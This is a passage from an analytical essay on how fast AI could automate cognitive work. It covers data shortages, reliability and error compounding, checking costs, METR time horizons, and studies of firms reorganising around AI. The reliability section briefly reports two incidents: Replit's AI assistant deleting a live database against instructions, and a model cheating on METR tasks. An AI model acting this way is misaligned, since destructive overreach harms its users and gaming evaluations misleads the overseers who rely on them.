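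The brain shows that much better learning is possible, but not how long it will take to find the method. Patel says that AI companies plan to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve the problem. Davidson's reply depends on that plan working.

### Davidson's reply, inside the data centre

Davidson expects AI to become superhuman at AI research and then to design an algorithm that can learn a job from no more examples than a person needs. He doesn't expect present algorithms to learn every job from millions of examples. On this view, the data for most jobs matters only after the new algorithm exists, and little is needed then.

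He concedes that data shortages could significantly delay when AI matches people at AI research. Developers have plenty of code but few records of research taste. Training on one task has also improved performance on others only slightly. If that continues, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the research workflow.

After that point, Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates on fixed hardware, though scale-dependent algorithms might hold it back. Data should be less of a problem here. The AI company has full access to the job its AI is learning, so it can see where the AI fails and write examples and tests to correct those failures. Researchers can also reuse the same data, so they don't need more of it to run more experiments. Davidson still expects two things to slow the explosion.

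One is what he calls the human-quality ceiling. So far developers have improved data by drawing on skill that people already have, such as by filtering out bad pages, building environments from existing software, and hiring experts. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once AI is better than the experts, this source runs out. The AI would then have to think for a long time to produce examples better than any it had seen, and set itself problems harder than any people have solved. This is possible, because a hard answer is usually easier to check than to find, but it takes more compute.

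AI may also face a "paradigm tax" when it invents new techniques. An AI that matches people at research overall will probably still learn less efficiently than they do, and make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. Much of that knowledge comes from people. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it, not just the original paper. When AI invents something as important as the transformer, none of this material will exist yet. The AI may therefore do worse than people on techniques it created, even if it matches them on techniques it inherited. It can write its own tutorials and practice problems, but that takes time and compute.

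Davidson argues that both slowdowns would delay the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In his example, AI takes four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, then one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second a month and a half, which is still much faster. He would be surprised if the slowdowns made the explosion more than twice as long.

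The estimate depends on the tax being about the same proportion at each step. That seems plausible for the loss of human tutorials, since later inventions won't have them either, and Davidson expects the tax to end altogether once AI learns efficiently enough. It is less certain for data quality. If problems get steadily harder to set and check as AI moves further beyond human understanding, the tax would be higher for later steps. But Davidson notes that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he thinks plausible, the ceiling on data quality can't matter much.

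A reader of the essay in Forethought's newsletter raised a more basic objection. The reader argued that good research taste on a moving frontier requires sample efficiency, because few results exist about new methods. An explosion might therefore need a learner about as efficient as a person before it could start, but in Davidson's account the explosion produces that learner. Davidson answers in a footnote that human researchers can keep doing the parts of the work where data is scarce, and that an AI without their help could get by with constant checking and long thought. This would let the process begin, but it gives no reason to expect great speed while the slow parts remain.

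### From digital tasks to the physical world

The step from research to everything else relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. Researchers designed the transformer for text and found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Davidson therefore expects a learning algorithm discovered on digital tasks to work on nearly all the rest. A company could develop it on coding and maths, test whether it could learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government IT systems, and keep only the versions that could.

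These examples support Davidson less than they seem to. Chess and Go have exact rules, so AlphaZero could play as many training games against itself as it needed. The transformer did spread to robots, but Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work, while a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. An algorithm can work in a new field and still need a huge amount of data there, but Davidson needs its data efficiency to carry over too. And since human learning evolved in the physical world, string theory is an example of transfer from physical problems to abstract ones, while Davidson needs transfer from abstract problems to physical ones.

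Davidson's better argument is that companies, unlike evolution, can test for transfer, because they would have some real tasks to check against as well as digital ones. Reed doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. They disagree about whether the learner that does best across very different digital tasks would also do best on real ones. Nobody has tested this with the kind of learner Davidson has in mind, because none exists.

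Sceptics often cite self-driving cars. Transformer summarises a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which developers followed a path similar to that of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. The developers took decades because safety limited how quickly a car could try things and learn from them. The case is good evidence about learners that need a lot of practice. It is weaker evidence about a learner that could drive after 20 hours of practice, and the disagreement is about whether such a learner will exist.

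Part of this dispute lies outside the modelled interval, because AI wouldn't have to control a body to do all the cognitive tasks on Davidson's list. It would have to understand physical settings, though, and that takes data about them.

### Recording the world's work

Davidson thinks gathering data on each job would take little time if everyone cooperated. A thousand people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, which would give AI about 300 years of experience within four months. If only one person does a job, AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice, which would take longer.

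Reed told Transformer that this kind of scheme would be slow. Suppose every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described the work aloud and helped the AI when it got stuck. Reed expects that companies would need months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that people would need more time to learn how to use the data. Small delays like these could lengthen takeoff by several years. McIntyre likewise thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current methods. Reed's objection is the stronger one against Davidson's plan, which assumes a learner that can cope with messy data. Four months of recording would also miss most of any yearly cycle, such as the preparation of annual accounts, and would capture few rare emergencies.

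Davidson is more worried that firms will refuse to share their data. A company's private data may set it apart from competitors, and an AI that learned from the data could serve those competitors too. AI companies today usually promise business customers never to train on their data. He first suggests that AI companies could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, perhaps in shares, because an AI trained on it could create so much value elsewhere.

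In a footnote on Forethought's newsletter, Davidson shows how this could fail even if everyone stands to gain. Suppose three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9, or $3 each if split equally. If only two sell, the industry makes $5, but the company that held out takes $4 of it because it is the scarce one. The two that sold are left with $1 between them, half what they started with, so each company would prefer to be the one that refuses. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

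Davidson has more confidence in exclusive deals. The AI company trains a version of its model on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it, so the firm keeps its advantage, though the AI learns more slowly than it would from pooled data. Firms may not trust the AI company to keep the agreement, the law may restrict what they do with customer records, and employees may resist training their replacements. Hollywood's actors and writers struck in 2023 partly over the use of their work to train AI. But once one firm in a competitive industry has automated, Davidson expects the rest to find it very hard to hold out. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

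Both limits in that guess matter for the length of takeoff. It covers only "most work", and hospitals, courts and government offices face less competition. The year also begins after the explosion, so it leaves out the earlier period, when Davidson himself thinks data might cause significant delay.

When firms refuse to share data, the realised interval gets longer, but the modelled interval gets longer only if AI has to learn a job from many firms at once. Davidson uses the word "readily" on the assumption that a firm makes automation a priority, and such a firm would presumably let the AI see its records. If those records are all the AI needs, other firms' refusal only delays adoption, but if it needs records from many firms, their refusal leaves it unable to do the job anywhere.

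### If the data stops improving

Davidson's 2023 figures allow a rough calculation of how much a data shortage would slow automation. In his first pass, one of the four orders of magnitude of effective compute between 20% and 100% automation comes from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. The other three come at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, of which software supplies roughly 0.13. They therefore take 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight.

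Suppose half of software progress comes from better data, and that half stops. Software then adds only about 0.07 orders of magnitude a year, total growth falls to 0.33, and the crossing takes nine years. If software instead improves sixfold a year, as in the previous section, it adds 0.78 orders of magnitude. With hardware and spending unchanged, the crossing takes 2.9 years, or 4.6 if half of the software progress stops.

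| Share of software progress that stops | Years at the 2023 software rate | Years with software improving sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Half | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Two-thirds | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| All | 11.3 | 11.3 |

The row for two-thirds uses the share that the small-model experiment suggests. A stall of half adds about a year and a half in either column, which lengthens the slower crossing by a fifth and the faster one by almost 60%. Running out of good data would therefore cause the largest proportional delay in forecasts that assume very fast software progress.

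These figures leave out AI's help with research, which shortens all of them. A sudden and permanent stop is also a harsh assumption. Companies have raised their spending on outside data to billions of dollars a year, and by some guesses they use about a fifth of their computing to generate data. Davidson told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way." AI could also take over much of the search for better text, because a researcher can test a method of choosing pages by training a small model on the pages it selects.

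Progress from data might shorten takeoff in one respect. Epoch AI suggests that it may depend less on growing training runs than algorithmic progress does. If so, AI systems could keep improving on the same chips by building better environments for one another. Epoch AI adds that nobody knows how far this could go, and that better data may also help more in larger runs.

A shortage of data on particular tasks would lengthen the modelled interval more than a general slowdown would, because it would mainly affect the tasks that AI reaches last. The shortage could also end abruptly. If the remaining tasks are held up because current methods need large amounts of data, a system that could learn from as little data as a human apprentice could bring many of them within reach in a year or two.

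## The objection that ability is not reliability

An AI that has learned to do a task may still sometimes fail at it. The automation curve leaves this out because it gives each task a single threshold. Real systems first succeed occasionally, later succeed most of the time, and only much later almost never fail. A firm can use an AI that succeeds most of the time, but someone has to check the results until failures are rare enough, or harmless enough, to let through.

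Davidson's definition accounts for reliability in principle, because it requires automation to be profitable. But forecasters mostly judge AI by average benchmark scores, and a firm can't tell from an average whether it can stop checking the AI's work. Nathan Witkin begins *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay in Arachne Mag, by asking why AI isn't replacing programmers and translators even though people work faster with it in experiments.

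### How errors multiply

Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A 99% success rate requires 99.99% per step, or one mistake in 10,000 steps. Raising the task's success rate from 37% to 99% takes a hundredfold cut in the error rate, although the score per step rises by only about one percentage point.

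The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, whatever happened before, and that the AI never repairs a mistake. If errors cluster in certain tasks, an AI with the same average accuracy completes more tasks. An AI that makes no mistakes on half its tasks and makes mistakes on 2% of steps in the other half still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

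Recovering from errors makes more difference. An agent that reviews each step and fixes nine out of ten mistakes cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which raises its success on the 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Coding agents already work somewhat like this when they run tests and fix whatever fails. The formula is therefore a poor forecast for agents that can tell when they have gone wrong, though it is a fair warning about those that can't.

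### The price of checking

How reliable an AI has to be depends on what checking costs and what a missed error costs. Suppose a person does a task for $100. An AI attempts it for $5, and a person can check the result for $30 and catch every error. If the AI has failed, a person redoes the task for $100. If nobody checks, each failure costs the firm $2,000. With s as the AI's success rate, the average costs are:

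checked AI = 5 + 30 + 100 × (1 − s)

unchecked AI = 5 + 2,000 × (1 − s)

Checked AI is cheaper than the person once the AI's success rate, s, passes 35%. Unchecked AI is cheaper than the person above about 95%, but cheaper than checked AI only above about 98.4%.

| AI's success rate | Checked AI | Unchecked AI | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $110 | $1,505 | person, $100 |
| 46% | $89 | $1,085 | checked AI |
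| 79% | $56 | $425 | checked AI |
| 90% | $45 | $205 | checked AI |
| 99% | $36 | $25 | unchecked AI |
| 99.9% | $35 | $7 | unchecked AI |

The three lowest success rates in the table are OpenAI's figures for its own agents: 25% on code that serves models, 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and 79% on monitoring training runs. At the example's prices, the company would gain a lot from using agents to monitor training runs, gain a little on research tasks and lose money on serving code. The real prices are different, and a failed attempt often leaves something useful behind. Still, a company with these success rates would want to use agents everywhere and have people check nearly all of their work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

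People therefore start using AI on a task long before it is fully automated. In between, the AI saves less labour than its success rate suggests. At a 46% success rate, a task that once took $100 of labour still takes $84 on average, with $30 spent checking the AI's work and $54 redoing its failures. Even if the AI never failed, checking would still cost $30, so the person could become at most about 3.3 times as productive. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over tasks outright, so the model overstates how much AI speeds up research while people are still checking its work.

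When checks are cheaper, firms can start using AI sooner, but they have reason to keep checking its work for longer. If a check costs $3 instead of $30, checked AI is worth using above a success rate of 8%, but unchecked AI is the better choice only above 99.8%. The delay in dropping checks matters little if the $3 check is a computer program, because dropping it would not remove a person from the task.

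Coding assistants spread widely although they often fail, because a programmer approves their suggestions before they take effect, whereas a refund issued by an AI customer-service agent takes effect at once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish in this way between helping a person and acting alone. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement.

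The $2,000 is also an average, which is misleading if a few failures cause most of the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this pattern as common for agents, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. If 999 failures in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the last costs $1 million, the average is about $2,000. A firm that ran a short trial would probably see only the $1,000 failures, put the average at $1,000 and drop the check at 96.7%. Short trials tend to miss failures like the one in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database against instructions.

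### Half the time and four times in five

METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are the best-known measure of how ability and reliability differ. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks to show how long they take a person. An AI agent attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% or 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses that success rate.

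Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures for recent models, taken from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column is the first horizon divided by the second.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
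| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

An AI's 80% horizon is roughly a sixth of its 50% horizon, so an AI that can do a two-day job half the time can do only a morning's work 80% of the time. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than compounding errors would predict. Agents fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones, so much depends on the particular task and not just on its number of steps.

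METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extending the fitted curve gives a rough estimate of three or four minutes for Mythos Preview, about 1/300 of its 50% horizon.

The highest time-horizon estimates are uncertain. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) did not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a June 2026 model that cheated on some tasks, METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure. The data file has no entries for the models that followed Mythos Preview.

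The gap Naam found between benchmarks and work inside companies is even wider for the benchmark trend as a whole. By September 2026, the trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's actual horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on the same work is probably around two hours, or ten times their 80% horizon.

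### Whether reliability comes with scale

Defenders of the compute-centric view reply that reliability is just more ability, and that it rises with effective compute like everything else. METR's data support them on the rate of improvement. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Eight months later, Mythos Preview's horizons were 7.6 times as long at 50% and 7.4 times as long at 80%.

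METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison isn't clean. On the current tasks alone, the 50% horizon grew 3.6-fold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and the 80% horizon grew 3.8-fold. Comparing a model only with its predecessor can still mislead. Opus 4.6 more than doubled its predecessor's 50% horizon but raised the 80% horizon by only 40%, so anyone who looked in February 2026 would have concluded that reliability was falling behind.

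Over longer periods, METR finds the two trends very similar and expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar too. The growth rates are also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

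If the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, so the 80% horizon trails by a constant delay. With a doubling time of about 129 days, METR's current fit, it reaches any given length about ten or eleven months after the 50% horizon. The extrapolated 99% horizon reaches that length almost three years after the 50% horizon. On these figures, reliability does improve with scale, but with a delay of months to years.

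In theory, repeated attempts are a quicker route to reliability. If each try at a task had an independent 46% chance of success and a checker could recognise a good result, five tries would produce one 95% of the time and eight would do so 99% of the time. But in METR's runs on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so retries could not have taken it past about two-thirds.

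Retries work much better when the AI has the ability but applies it unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly at the first try, and they got at least one right in every group. They got all four right in only 85.8% of groups on average, slightly below the 89% expected if errors were independent and accuracy were 97%. The exam includes only question types that some leading model had failed, so the error rates are higher than on simple questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, where longer reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

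Retries and self-correction both depend on a check that costs less than human review and is nearly as good. In mathematics, Lean can check proofs automatically, so an AI can fail a thousand times before finding a proof without anyone having to read the failures. Automatic checks are weaker in programming, where SWE-bench's grader accepts many solutions that human maintainers wouldn't. There is hardly any such check for choosing a research direction. Automatic checking can therefore lead to full automation of the most checkable tasks quickly, but it does much less for the others.

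### Consistency measured by itself

METR's horizons can't separate an agent that succeeds every time on half of the tasks from one that succeeds half the time on each. Rabanser and colleagues built measures that can. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with 26 tasks that survived an earlier check for errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the tools fail at random, and they asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. One of their measures is:

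outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2s − 1)²

Here s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. A firm could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

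Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Models handled broken tools well but often had trouble when the same request was reworded. Larger models were frequently less consistent than smaller ones, which fits poorly with the idea that scale brings reliability. This may be because they know more ways of tackling a problem. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their accuracy had improved more than their reliability. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, part of the same project, shows a similar gap on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2%, while the broader consistency score rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

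This weakens the compute-centric view less than it seems to. The researchers designed their measures so that a model's score wouldn't rise merely because it got more answers right. Gemini's failure rate on GAIA fell from 53% to 21% over the same period, and that rate is what matters to a firm that checks every result. The researchers' overall score also gives weight to whether an agent takes the same actions and spends the same amount each time, which many customers wouldn't care about. The two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, cover a small part of paid work.

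The low scores do show that firms still can't tell which results to check. Knowing this would be worth a great deal. Suppose the AI in the earlier example, at 90% success, marks 15% of its results as doubtful, and these include nine-tenths of its failures. If the firm checks only those results, the average cost is $38.50, against $45 for checking everything, and the person's share of the work falls from $40 to $13.50. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success much better than it used to. Models also got better at telling their own good answers from their bad ones on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

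The researchers consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is never wrong, but note that current models are far from that, and expect this to remain true because harder benchmarks will keep appearing. But full automation requires success only on a fixed list of tasks that people do today, not on ever harder benchmarks. On that list, capability could in time make the distinction between ability and reliability unimportant.

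### Work in which a failure is a disaster

At the example's prices, a firm can stop checking at a 98.4% success rate if a missed error costs $2,000, but needs a 99.997% rate if it costs $1 million. Some industries already have stricter standards. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the strictest international standard for industrial safety systems requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

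Even if a system already meets a high standard of reliability, showing that it does takes time. To be 95% sure that failures are rarer than one in n attempts, a tester needs about 3n attempts without a failure. For 99.997% reliability, that is about 100,000 attempts. Software can run that many overnight if a simulation is good enough, but a system that deals with patients or aircraft needs real cases.

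Waymo, the obvious precedent, spent more than a decade on its cars before it opened a fully driverless service to the public. It began with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new and the weather is good. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a person at the wheel, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg observes that Waymo made its cars reliable within a small area first and then extended their abilities, while developers of language-model agents have released very capable systems and left reliability for later.

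The self-driving precedent may overstate the delay for cognitive work, because an AI that drafts a contract can check it again before anyone signs, while a car can't undo a collision. Davidson also compares AI with human professionals, who make mistakes too, and Waymo's cars are well past that standard. If customers or courts demand more of machines than of people, that lengthens the realised interval but not the time until AI matches people.

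### A higher bar for the last tasks, or one gain for all of them

If every task needed the same success rate, reliability would delay the start and end of takeoff equally and leave the modelled interval unchanged. The interval lengthens when the last tasks need a much higher success rate than the first. As an upper-end case, suppose 50% success is enough for the first fifth of tasks, but the last tasks need 99%. Using METR's ratio and doubling time, this difference adds almost three years, about as long as Davidson's median estimate for the whole interval.

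The three-year delay is too long for several reasons. Tasks where AI is useful at 50% success need a person to check the output, so they don't fit Davidson's definition of automation well. The true starting success rate is probably nearer 80% or 90%. Faster AI research while reliability is rising would shorten the delay. The 99% horizon is also an extrapolation, and extending it from software tasks to all cognitive work is a large step. An extra year or so seems easier to defend than three, with more for medicine, law and other work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

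The opposite case is a general improvement that makes AI more reliable at everything. If a new method cut failure rates tenfold, every task on which AI succeeded between about 84% and 98.4% of the time would pass 98.4% at once, and firms could drop the checks on all of them within a short period. Fithian's finding that tasks of two to thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI makes this a little more plausible, because a modest improvement might extend a 99% horizon from three or four minutes, at the bottom of that range, to half an hour.

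Nobody has yet found a method that makes AI reliable at the tasks it can already do. The closest candidate, reasoning training, raised accuracy more than reliability. Meanwhile, people are checking AI's work on a growing number of tasks that it nearly always gets right. The longer this continues, the more of those tasks could be automated at once if such a method is found.

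## The objection that work has to be reorganised

An AI that never makes a mistake at a task still won't do it until a firm reorganises its work. Suppose an AI can judge insurance claims as well as an experienced handler. The insurer first has to connect it to the policy records, the repair estimates and the payment system, some of which may be decades old. Its lawyers have to settle who pays if the AI wrongly refuses a claim. Managers have to retrain the handlers for other work and redesign the steps around the decision, because otherwise a claim the AI decides in two seconds may wait a week for a signature.

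The Full Takeoff Model leaves all of this out. Many critics who raise this objection expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they disagree less with the forecast of what AI will be able to do. They doubt that its impact will keep up with its capabilities.

### The year that "readily" allows

Davidson's definition allows for some reorganisation, since AI can "readily" perform a task even if a firm that makes automation a priority would need up to a year to reorganise. The one-year limit is a test of the AI, not a forecast of what firms will do. If an insurer would need three years to fit today's AI into its claims department, that AI can't readily handle claims, however well it judges them. A more capable AI that takes less time to fit in might meet the limit.

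The difficulty of reorganising work therefore raises the level of AI needed to automate the first 20% of tasks, so Davidson treats it as a reason for a smaller effective FLOP gap. He cites a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but all tasks in very few. Firms usually had to redesign jobs to benefit.

One company comes close to meeting Davidson's condition that a firm make automation a priority. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The target was the number of merged pull requests, which are changes to the code that become part of the product after colleagues review them. The firm paid for AI tools without limiting their use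 and encouraged staff to experiment. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months.

Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the firm reached its target in the tenth month. The announcement changed little. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, roughly doubling after nine months. The study by He and colleagues is more cautious about how much of the increase AI caused. Its main estimate, which excludes firm-wide trends, is a 1.46-fold gain.

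Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause, but the difference suggests that firms running on old systems may gain less. Reviewing also became a bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise.

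These results make Davidson's one-year figure look possible but optimistic. The firm took ten months to double the output of one stage of one kind of work, and people still directed that work rather than handing it over to AI. He and colleagues describe the firm as an unusually favourable site and suggest treating its gains as an upper bound. A bank or hospital that tried to hand a whole task over to this kind of AI would probably need longer.

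### More code than finished software

Pull requests measure developers' activity rather than the finished products customers pay for. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both by combining Microsoft's records of who used AI tools with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI undetected.

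The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to about 180%. The effect was much smaller on measures closer to a finished product:

| Measure | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
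|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the stages that people still handle, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, it gives:

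output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1 and the amount of code rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, output would rise only to 1.26. Better code-writing AI could therefore add almost nothing more until firms changed what people do at the next stage.

The Full Takeoff Model uses the same kind of formula to calculate how much partial automation speeds up research and production, but Davidson's best guess for the exponent is −0.5, not −3. With his value, automating half of all tasks raises output to at most eight times its original level. With an exponent of −3, the limit is about 2.5 times. In both cases, a factor of two comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do, which the model assumes happens without delay. The two exponents aren't strictly comparable, because Demirer and colleagues measured stages of software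 production and Davidson was guessing about tasks across the economy. The −3 estimate may also be low because firms had little time to reorganise.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. They counted new apps on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and measured use by ratings or downloads. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on most of these sites, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of them. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

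Bottlenecks of this kind can move. In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Demirer advises firms to look at where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. The software firm in He's study did something like this when it handed much of its reviewing to AI. A release that depends on customers, lawyers or regulators is harder to speed up this way.

### Diffusion as the pace-setter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this pattern to hold for the whole economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, when people and firms start using those products. They argue that diffusion, the wider social process by which adoption spreads, takes decades because it can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change. A sudden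 improvement in AI methods would therefore not by itself cause a sudden change in the economy.

The main precedent for this objection is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners saw substantial efficiency gains only when they redesigned the entire factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the right design in advance, so firms in many industries had to find it by experiment.

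AI can reach a billion devices overnight, which electric motors couldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't necessarily use a technology just because it is available. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, and AI agents have since taken on much longer tasks, so the figures are better evidence that adoption can be shallow than that it is still shallow.

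Where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns slow diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because testers can more easily foresee how a simple model will behave. A more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect sepsis before the doctor does.

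Safety concerns can limit an AI system's learning as well as its use, as they did with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need a separate cycle of trial and improvement in every sector and, for complex tasks, in every organisation, because much of a firm's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads.

Kapoor and Narayanan take AI's potential more seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), a newer essay with Rishi Bommasani. The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For example, even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials take years. They go on to ask, as many people don't, how regulators and researchers could make testing faster, such as by simulating some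 of it on computers. On this view the lag depends partly on choices that governments and firms have yet to make, so we can't work out its length from the history of electricity or a capability forecast.

### What firms report

The United States Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows use under the new wording rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If use keeps growing at that pace along an S-shaped curve, half of American firms will be using AI around the end of 2028 and nine-tenths in 2033.

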